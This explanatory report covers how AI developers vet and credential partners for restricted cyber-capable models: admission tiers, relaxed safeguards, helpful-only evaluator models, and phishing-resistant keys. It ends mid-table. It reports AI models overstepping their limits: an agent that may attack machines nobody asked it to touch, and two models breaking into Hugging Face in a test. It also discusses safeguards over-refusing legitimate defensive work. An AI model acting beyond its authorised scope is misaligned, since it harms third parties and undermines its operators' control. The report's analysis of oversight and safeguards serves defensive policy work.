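# Contractual and technical controls for trusted-tester programs of hazardous AI models

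## What trusted-tester programs are and who takes part in them

In a trusted-tester program, an AI developer gives vetted outsiders access to a model, or to capabilities of a model, that it withholds from the public. Developers run these programs for hazardous models, meaning models whose developer or government judges that unrestricted use could seriously aid cyberattacks, biological weapons or similar harm. The organizations a developer admits, called partners, include software companies, banks, utilities, public agencies and outside evaluators. Some programs also admit individuals.

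The best-documented programs are American, date from 2026 and concern cybersecurity. That year, models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry the companies that built them.

### Why a developer lets some people in

Securing software and attacking it both start with finding its flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from an engineer about to write a patch or from someone planning a break-in. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the engineer. OpenAI conceded that earlier restrictions had hindered legitimate work.

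The overlap extends to attack code. A proof of concept is a small working attack that demonstrates a flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that defenders mainly use it as evidence that a bug matters, which helps them decide what to fix first. They cite figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which worked with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. Mozilla credited the model with 271 bugs fixed for a single version of Firefox and rated 180 of them as high severity. If a model finds bugs but refuses to write exploits, a maintainer has a long list of bugs and little evidence of which to fix first.

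OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. If that is right, a developer can loosen restrictions for some people without loosening them for everyone.

A restricted program also gives defenders time to prepare before models of the same class become widely available. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class as its own within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without protections against misuse. It also said it could not release its own model generally until safeguards existed that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds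 necessary to me* (2026).

The weakness of these programs is that only selected participants get the head start. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when its program had room for about 200 organizations. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders cannot safely depend on a handful of companies for access, and they want models with downloadable weights to be available too.

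### Four kinds of program

In a closed preview, the developer gives a limited group of companies a model that nobody else can use. The current example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, launched on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Eleven outside organizations joined as launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic announced about 150 more members, many in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more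 than 100 million people.

A standing verification scheme takes applications. The developer checks who the applicant is and what the work involves, then relaxes its safeguards, which are the refusals and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users |
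|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Every tier includes recent Mythos models. About fifty organizations had access to this class of model in April. Within six months, a freelance bug hunter could apply for access, with a target response time of two days. Only the cyber safeguards change; the biology filters stay in place at every tier.

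OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is a similar scheme. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its existing models, and OpenAI does the same for most approved users. For a smaller group, OpenAI has also trained separate models that refuse less, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Outside evaluators get access so they can measure what a model is able to do. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to test its cyber capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic gave the same two bodies several early versions of its filters to attack.

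Evaluators' access to a model varies widely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (sending questions and reading answers), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (a full view, with the ability to retrain the model). Even with black-box access, an evaluator may work with a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusals, because refusals hide what the model could do. This version can be more dangerous than anything available to paying customers, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

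Officials have a say in who the partners are when a program uses a government-approved list. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began previewing its model GPT-5.6 Sol with roughly 20 customers, all of them approved by the Trump administration according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to this as a long-term default. A program can also be of more than one kind. Anthropic, for instance, reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

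Trusted-tester programs for hazardous models differ from beta testing, although both use the same vocabulary. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes Google's "Trusted Tester" program for its Gemini app, which gives a small group of users new features before launch. If one of those testers lends a phone to a friend, the main consequence is that someone outside the program sees a feature early.

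Developers usually don't give partners the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. Partners normally send requests to a model that stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can withdraw access later. Charnock and colleagues describe ways to give evaluators some grey-box and white-box tools while the model stays on those servers.

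### The path of one request

Suppose a tester at a bank with Red Team Access asks the model whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's own payment software.

The bank controls the start of the path, deciding who joins the team, whether to run a background check and which laptop the tester uses. If the tester is a contractor, another company may hire and supervise them, and the bank then knows less about them. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply in its own right. Even without any hacking, the tester can lend the login to a colleague or use the model on a system that the bank has no authority to test. Identity checks won't catch the second problem, because the tester is an approved user.

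The request then passes through the bank's account, and for that it needs a credential:

- An API key is a long secret string that a program sends along with each request. (An API is the interface through which one program talks to another.) Ordinary keys work for whoever has a copy.
- A token does a similar job, but the service usually issues it after a login and lets it expire.
- Multi-factor authentication asks for another proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a physical security key.

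An administrator at the bank decides which workspace (a compartment of the account) has the special access and who belongs to it. A thief may steal a key, or an insider may sell the use of one. The bank may also unintentionally send the public's questions to a model with relaxed safeguards if it runs a customer chatbot from the same workspace. OpenAI forbids resale and "proxying" (passing other people's requests through one's own account), and wants a workspace reserved for internal security work. Anthropic offers a similar separation, except on its Team plans, where access applies to every user in the organization.

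Many partners reach the model through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which then controls part of the path between the partner and the model. OpenAI warned in April that on third-party platforms it may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but as of October 2026 Bedrock did not support it. Anthropic therefore limited the program on Bedrock to organizations with an exemption from data retention. Such an exemption allows zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep prompts and outputs after answering.

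OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for that model. Training teaches the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse, check the answer as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, the answer may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if it fails that review. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account. These layers sometimes miss attacks and sometimes block legitimate work. The developer has relaxed some of them for approved users' accounts, so someone who steals an approved bank's key faces weaker filters than an ordinary subscriber does.

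The model is also a link, because it may act as well as answer questions. In February, OpenAI described its models as able to work on their own for hours or even days. A model with tools can run code and probe networks, and if the bank has not fully isolated its test environment from the open internet, the model may attack a machine nobody asked it to touch. Control is divided because the developer trained the model, while the bank (or an evaluator, in other programs) built the environment.

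The last stage is the output, which might be a working exploit for an unpatched flaw. It sits on the bank's computers, where neither the developer nor the host can retrieve it. Cutting off the account only stops further requests. Such exploits can be valuable. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker's public offer in 2024 of $5–7 million for iPhone "zero-days" (attacks on unpatched flaws), but they stress that this is the price of a reliable, exclusive capability, which most bugs a model reports do not provide. When a security firm uses the model on behalf of clients, Anthropic tries to contain the output by letting the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw answers.

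### What a contract does and what a technical control does

Contracts and technical controls support a rule against lending logins in different ways. A contract makes lending a breach, gives the developer grounds to end access, and can settle who pays for the damage, for example through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover specified losses of the other. But a colleague who borrows the login can still use it. If the credential works only with a secret key stored in the tester's laptop, a copied password is useless on another machine. If the service logs each device, the developer can at least see that an unfamiliar device is being used. However, logging doesn't compensate anyone for losses, and software is poorly placed to judge whether a system's owner really agreed to a test.

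A contract also binds only the parties to it, so it does not bind a thief. At most, it can hold the partner responsible for allowing a theft, which may give the partner a good reason to improve its security.

Anthropic uses both contractual and technical controls, sometimes for closely related requirements. In its Console, the product for direct API customers, the software counts the approved users in the two higher tiers. If a partner exceeds the limit, every workspace loses the special access until the number comes down. The partner also attests that it carries out background checks, which the software cannot confirm. Charnock and colleagues find the same mix in proposals for evaluators, with non-disclosure agreements alongside temporary accounts that switch off automatically, and they add physical measures such as supervised reading rooms.

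Contractual controls probably depend more on technical controls than the reverse. A key tied to one laptop prevents casual lending whether or not a clause forbids it, while a clause that nobody can check deters only people who were already inclined to obey. The two can also conflict. For example, if a partner negotiates zero data retention, the developer no longer has the records it might have used to show a breach of the contract's other terms.

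## Deciding which organizations and people are admitted

Before a bank's tester can use a restricted model, the developer has to decide whether to admit the bank. This requires three separate judgments: whether the applicant is who it says it is, whether it can do the work safely and someone will answer for it if things go wrong, and whether it wants the model for a purpose the developer is prepared to support.

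An applicant can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A member of a ransomware gang may hold a genuine passport. A highly certified tester can still attack a system without the owner's permission. A rural hospital may have a good reason for wanting the model but no staff who can keep a working exploit from leaking.

An applicant's identity and competence are much easier to check than their purpose. A document can confirm identity in minutes, and audits, credits and past clients provide evidence of competence. Purpose concerns what the applicant will do in the future, so the developer mostly has to take their word for it.

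### What Anthropic asks for

Everyone who applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program goes through an identity check. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and accept the terms. Defense Access is mostly an identity check. It requires little else beyond these steps except a promise to follow some rules on logins and keys, and the two-day review target leaves enough time to check an ID and read a short description of the applicant's work.

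Competence starts to matter at Red Team Access, and the evidence for it depends on the kind of applicant. Outside bodies provide much of this evidence, including CVE credits and security audits. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, and the credit names whoever found the flaw. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type II are independent audits of how an organization manages its security.

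| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security program (such as one of those audits, or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old); the team's name, lead and rough headcount; confirmation that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance; and certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
| Testing firm | One of: the right to issue CVE numbers, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
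| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with offensive-security certifications; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year |
| Government red team | As for an in-house team, but without the proof of a security program |

Most of this evidence bears on competence and accountability. Only the confirmation about advance approval concerns purpose, and it is a promise about future tests. The requirements are also uneven, since a bank's own red team must assemble a small set of documents, while a testing firm can qualify for consideration with a single recent CVE credit. That credit is probably weaker evidence than it used to be, because models now make it much easier to find a flaw and write it up. Anthropic does say that matching a row doesn't guarantee approval.

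Red Team decisions are meant to take two weeks, although high demand was slowing reviews in October. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get access at that tier while they wait.

For Specialized Access, an organization must show that it has permission to test the critical systems this tier covers and list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid, for example, does not by itself qualify an organization. Anthropic reviews applications jointly with the US government and sets no target time for these reviews. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), existing members of Project Glasswing were to move into this tier, which gives them a shorter route. Anthropic originally chose those members because their software was critical, which is a different test from the one new applicants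 face.

The caps of 75 and 25 approved users in the two higher tiers stop a large company from treating one approval as a company-wide licence. All account administrators count towards the cap, and anyone the company adds must belong to the team named in the application.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with stated malicious intent. Few attackers will state their intent, so the last prohibition will exclude few of them. By default, approval covers only independent bug hunting and security work on the organization's own systems. Work for clients needs a separate application.

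### OpenAI's form, and the programs for biology

OpenAI relies more on the applicant's own statements. A company applying for Trusted Access for Cyber describes its organization, contact person, existing relationship with OpenAI and plans for the model. It then goes through a short check of a government ID and basic business details. By submitting the form, the company warrants that its answers are true and promises to report material changes. Giving a false answer or failing to correct an outdated one is a material breach of contract.

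Signed agreements work well on companies with something to lose. A shell company set up to obtain access would sign any agreement, so Anthropic's demand for accreditations or past clients is probably more effective against that kind of applicant.

The contract restricts customers to "Approved Use Cases", meaning "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids exploitation, credential theft, malware and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next), among other things, but exempts malware analysis and authorized security testing. The same exploit can therefore be abuse or an approved use, often depending only on whether the system's owner agreed to it. OpenAI can't tell from the prompt whether the owner agreed. OpenAI also leaves customers to judge which of their staff have a valid need for access.

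The terms for government work are narrower. Users must support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. A defense contractor could use this version to protect a government network, but using it on the contractor's own payroll system would break the terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate program for biology. Anthropic's is the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before admitting an institution, OpenAI reviews indicators of its governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. OpenAI offers individual biology researchers nothing comparable to Defense Access. One plausible reason is that a bug hunter can do useful work alone with a laptop, whereas hazardous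 biology needs a laboratory, which an institution usually supervises.

### The argument for selective access

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the general strategy of choosing who gets a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The argument for it depends on four premises.

1. The capability helps both attackers and defenders.
2. Defenders who get it early can use the time to make systems safer.
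3. The developer can tell the people it approves from attackers.
4. The restriction lasts long enough for the head start to matter.

Few people dispute that AI cyber capability helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's general models block most cyber work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a British government finding from March 2026 that the best public models had gone, over eighteen months, from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it.

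Withholding a model that finds software flaws does little to stop attackers who use stolen passwords. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and through misused credentials in 22%. This is a better reason to doubt the value of restricting access than the low exploitation count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. But defenders found and reported those flaws, so a successful program would also produce a low number.

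#### How much defenders gained

The usual first evidence that early access gives a useful head start is the number of vulnerabilities found. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high severity so far. The partners' figures come from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that is an extrapolation.

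How many of the 129,000 have the partners fixed? Nobody outside can tell. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find flaws in their own software and patch them quietly. Outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, which Anthropic publishes on a dashboard. These are a separate set from the partners' 129,000, and on 2 November they stood as follows:

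| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 patches because it counts only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen explains that the figure of 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, and adds that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. The larger figure seems fairer. Many reports were also recent, since the ledger had grown by more than 4,600 entries in two months, and patches take time. But the rate was similar in the spring. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported 75 patches for 530 serious flaws,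 and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Some of the delay comes from incorrect reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports that Anthropic sent. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic has sent thousands of reports straight to maintainers without that review.

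Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple way to see why finding flaws faster doesn't fix them faster. They split the cost of a bug-hunting campaign into generating candidates, validating them, proving their impact, preparing a fix, and getting that fix reviewed and shipped. The cost of validation is

C = N × h × w,

where N is the number of candidates, h the hours needed to check each one and w the checker's hourly cost. A model pushes N up very cheaply. Unless it also supplies evidence that brings h down, the bill for human labor rises in proportion. If checking one candidate took two hours, Anthropic's 37,966 would occupy 38 people for a year.

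Large companies have this problem too. In a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises shelved or closed findings that they had not confirmed (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*). Glasswing's partners include many large companies, though the survey wasn't about Glasswing.

Early access has led to real fixes, but far fewer than the discovery figures suggest. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. This matters for admission because a company that can patch its own code turns early access into safer software fairly directly, while a partner that scans other people's code may mainly add to their backlog of unfixed flaws. The evidence Anthropic asks for shows whether a red team can find and exploit flaws, but includes very little about whether anyone will fix them.

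#### Telling defenders from attackers

Anthropic tested what each level of access permits by running Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark, according to The Hacker News. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as it did without safeguards.

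The harm from a wrong decision therefore depends heavily on the tier. An impostor with Defense Access gains fairly little, at least on tasks like these, while one with Red Team Access gets the full capability, with monitoring as the main remaining safeguard. It makes sense that Anthropic spends two days on a Defense Access application and two weeks on one for Red Team Access.

It is hard to say whether two weeks of vetting is enough. OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. The checks should stop an opportunistic criminal who has no company or references and is unwilling to show a passport. But a state intelligence service could register a testing firm, hire two certified testers, do honest work for a year and then apply. Vetting would delay such an attacker and create a paper trail, but it probably wouldn't keep them out.

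#### How long the restriction lasts

A restriction on one company's model matters less once somebody releases a similar model with downloadable weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used 70 narrow cyber tasks to measure how far such open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

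The evidence from July doesn't fully support the conclusion Uren (2026) reached in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that there was little left to protect. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop working exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, software that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the 32% score as well behind the closed frontier, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says the same of the model's results across the whole evaluation.

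Price matters as well as capability, because an attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can afford many more attempts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open-weight releases, cites AISI's estimates of the cost of one long run on a simulated network. At advertised prices, the run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

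According to the same paper, the lag between release dates shouldn't be read as the length of the head start. Attackers need time to switch to a new model and build tools around it, which makes the head start longer, but defenders use up some of that time installing patches. As a rough calculation, if open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, by four to seven months, an equivalent would have been due between August and November. By early November, maintainers had patched one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict future models, and the lag behind Mythos may well be longer. If it isn't, the head start was too short for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, even if it helped Microsoft.

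### Who gets left out, and who decides

In *The Hugging Face Hack*, ORF Middle East criticizes American developers for limiting their most capable cyber models to a few hundred approved organizations, since developers cannot predict who will be attacked next when they draw up their lists. Its example is Hugging Face, a data-sharing platform that two OpenAI models broke into during an internal test in July 2026. ORF argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defense in the near term for most states and companies.

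Developers have partly addressed this. Anthropic has opened Defense Access to individuals and offers free scans to open-source projects. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a further $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers. But credits pay for more use of the model, and these projects mostly lack people to check and fix what it finds. Foreign defenders, such as a power company outside the United States, have to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic to get Specialized Access, the highest tier.

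A different complaint is that private companies now decide what counts as legitimate security research. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulating bodies to run tiered access instead. They compare three options for who assigns AI systems to tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independent verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority but are slow and work with coarse rules. They prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body that would certify decisions against published criteria.

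Anthropic already relies on outside auditors, accreditation schemes and the CVE system to vouch for applicants. A regulator would also be unlikely to answer a freelance bug hunter in two days. But when Anthropic refuses applicants, its remedy is to let them reapply after seven days, and it judges the new application itself. An independent appeal for refused applicants would address much of Toh and Jain's concern without slowing down the easy cases.

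Some of those refusals will be mistakes. For example, a firm that two talented, self-taught testers started six months ago is too young for Red Team Access unless it has a recent CVE credit or one of the other formal proofs. As individuals, the testers can get only Defense Access, where the safeguards may block much of their work. In biology, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Developers probably have an incentive to be cautious, because they lose only one customer when they wrongly reject a researcher, while an approved user's attack on a hospital would make the news.

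The hardest weakness to fix seems to be that vetting happens at the start, while staff and purposes keep changing. An in-house red team gives Anthropic the team's name, its lead and a rough headcount, so from the first day Anthropic is vetting the employer more than the individual users. The partner's administrator can then add colleagues from that team without a new application. OpenAI approves specific user IDs, which helps, and requires customers to report material changes. Neither Anthropic's program guide nor OpenAI's terms set an expiry date for approvals.

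A tester's purpose can change after approval without anyone lying. Suppose a bank's team is approved to test the bank's payment software, and a year later the bank buys a smaller lender and asks the team to test the lender's systems too. Perhaps nobody has yet worked out who at the lender can authorize a test. The bank initially decides whether this counts as a material change.

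## Access credentials and how sharing is prevented

After approving the bank's red team, a developer identifies the team's requests by an access credential, such as a login, an API key or a token. Anyone else who uses the credential gets access without being vetted.

### Four ways outsiders get in

Credential sharing happens when a credential holder knowingly lets someone the developer has not approved use the credential or the model behind it. People use the phrase for four different situations, and login controls help with some much more than others.

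| Situation | Example | Can a login control stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A criminal copies an API key from the bank's code | Largely, if a copy of the credential doesn't work |
| Lending | A tester lets a colleague in another department log in as them | Partly; the tester can still hand over an unlocked laptop |
| Shared account | Twelve testers use one team login | Only if the bank gives each of them a separate login |
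| Pass-through | The bank's chatbot sends customers' questions to the approved account | No, because the login is genuine |

Theft isn't sharing under this definition, because the holder never agreed to it. A shared account may not count as sharing either, if the developer has approved all twelve testers. But if one of them misuses the model, the bank may be unable to tell who it was. Pass-through can give access to the most people, even though none of them has the credential.

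OpenAI's contract for companies defines "Approved Access Credentials" as the organization's ID, its API keys and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer may not give these credentials to third parties, and may not share or sell the model's capabilities to them without OpenAI's written consent. The ban on sharing capabilities also covers a customer that keeps its key secret but sells the model's answers. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the credentials, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects unauthorized use.

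The clause limits access to staff with "a valid need", which rules out lending a login to a colleague without one. It doesn't expressly forbid one qualified tester from using another's login, although OpenAI's approval of specific user IDs would make little sense if testers could share them.

### Why a copied API key works

Suppose the bank's tester writes a script that sends code to the model for review.

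1. An administrator creates an API key. The service generates a long random string and records which organization and project it belongs to.
2. The tester puts the string in the script's settings.
3. The script sends the string with every request.
4. The service looks up the string, finds the bank's project and applies that project's permissions, including its relaxed safeguards.

The lookup doesn't depend on who sent the request or which computer it came from. An ordinary API key is therefore a bearer credential, and a copy works as well as the original because the service receives the same string from both. The original keeps working after someone copies it, so the bank may not notice the theft for some time.

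Encrypting the connection protects the key only while it is being sent. Most of the danger is at the bank's end, where people paste keys into code, settings files and chat messages. Replacing the key regularly limits how long a stolen copy works, but it doesn't stop a tester from deliberately sharing keys, since they can share the new one too.

### Credentials that resist copying

A bound credential works only together with a secret key in a particular device or workload (a running program).

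#### Hardware passkeys

For people, the most common version is a passkey on a small USB device. When the user registers the device with a website, the device creates two mathematically linked keys. The private key never leaves the device. The website stores the public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. A login then works like this:

1. The website sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
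2. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to and passes both to the device.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it has one, and the user touches the device, it signs the challenge and the address.
4. The website checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

A fake login page can copy the real one's appearance and forward its challenge, but the browser reports the fake page's address, and the device has no private key for that address. A code sent by text message lacks this protection because the user can type it into any page. An attacker also can't reuse a recorded signature, because each login uses a new challenge. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, no phishing email can steal a physical key (*OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*).

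Software passkeys also resist phishing, but many sync between devices, and some password managers let people share them. A hardware key is harder to share because only one person can have it at a time.

The passkey protects the login but not necessarily the session that follows. After a login, a website usually gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every click. This token is normally a bearer credential, meaning that anyone who has it can use it, so malware on the laptop can copy it and an attacker can then use the account without the passkey. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, an account setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys, partly addresses this with shorter sessions, an email at each login and a list of active sessions that the user can end.

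#### Tokens tied to a key

Two internet standards extend the binding to every request. In an ordinary secure connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Under the standard RFC 8705, the token includes a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection using a different certificate.

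The other standard, DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), doesn't need client certificates. For each request, the client uses its private key to sign a short message containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key.

AI developers have started to offer something similar. Once a customer activates a certificate for a project, OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* requires an accepted client certificate with every API request, in addition to the usual key or token. OpenAI says the feature is still in beta and doesn't cover the web dashboard. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes an equivalent that enterprise customers can request. Client certificates would do the most to make a copied API key useless, but neither OpenAI's onboarding guide nor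 Anthropic's program guide requires them for access to cyber models.

#### Workload identity federation

Anthropic has focused on eliminating long-lived keys. With workload identity federation, the partner's software proves its identity to the service and receives short-lived tokens, so the partner has no permanent key to store or leak.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains the setup. The partner already has an identity provider, such as its cloud platform, that can vouch for the programs it runs. An administrator registers that provider with Anthropic and creates a service account, which is an identity for software with no email address or password. The administrator then writes a rule about which programs may use the service account. From then on:

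1. The provider gives the program a signed statement of its identity.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the provider's public key and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns a token for the service account, which lasts an hour by default and a day at most.
5. The program sends the token with each request and gets a new one before it expires.

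Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* gives the example of GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code. Its signed statement names the repository and what triggered the job, such as a change to a particular branch. The bank could write a rule that accepts only jobs from the main branch of its security team's repository. Anyone who can change the code there can then use the model, so the bank also has to control who may edit that branch.

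A careless rule can undo much of the benefit. If it accepts any job from the repository, it also accepts jobs triggered by pull requests, which are proposed changes that may not have been reviewed. Anthropic also warns that its software uses any API key it finds before it tries federation, so a bank could complete the whole setup and still be running on an old key that somebody forgot to delete.

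The signed statement can be single-use, according to the *Tutorial* from Defakto, a company that issues such identities. The token the program gets in return is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use it until it expires. Federation therefore makes a theft less valuable but doesn't prevent it.

### What the programs require

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which only organizations can apply for, adds models trained for cybersecurity. A stolen Red credential is much more useful to an attacker than a stolen Blue one, judging by an internal test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced work such as developing exploit chains, while a general model with Blue access completed 2%.

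OpenAI tightened its login rule for individuals during 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need the new setting from June 1. Software passkeys were enough at first, but OpenAI then required a hardware key from September 1. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members without one would return to standard model access. OpenAI's current guide gives existing members until October 1, so the deadline seems to have been extended by a month. The guide also states that a synced passkey doesn't satisfy the rule, although members can keep one on the account alongside the hardware key.

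The setting also turns off password resets by email, so an attacker who takes over a researcher's mailbox can't use one to get around the hardware key. Users who lose their keys need a recovery key saved in advance, and OpenAI makes them wait 48 hours after entering it. Users who have neither may lose the account permanently.

Advanced Account Security isn't available on company-managed accounts. In April, OpenAI let organizations attest instead that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant. Single sign-on means that staff log in to outside services through their employer's login system. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now tells organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red.

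OpenAI checks that a lone researcher with Blue access has a hardware key, but it lets a company with Red access log its staff in through the company's own system, whose strength depends largely on the company. There is a reasonable case for this, since an employer can shut off a departing tester's login, but a bank with weak single sign-on could be an easier target than a lone researcher.

Anthropic's credential rules depend on the tier. Its Defense Access tier currently requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for this tier and stop accepting static keys. It recommends moving to federation before then.

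The table shows which of the main requirements the service enforces and which the partner only attests to.

| Requirement | Where it applies | How the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | OpenAI, individual members | Enforced when the member sets up access |
| Single sign-on | OpenAI, Daybreak Red | The partner turns it on; OpenAI verifies the security setup for its GPT-6 Cyber model |
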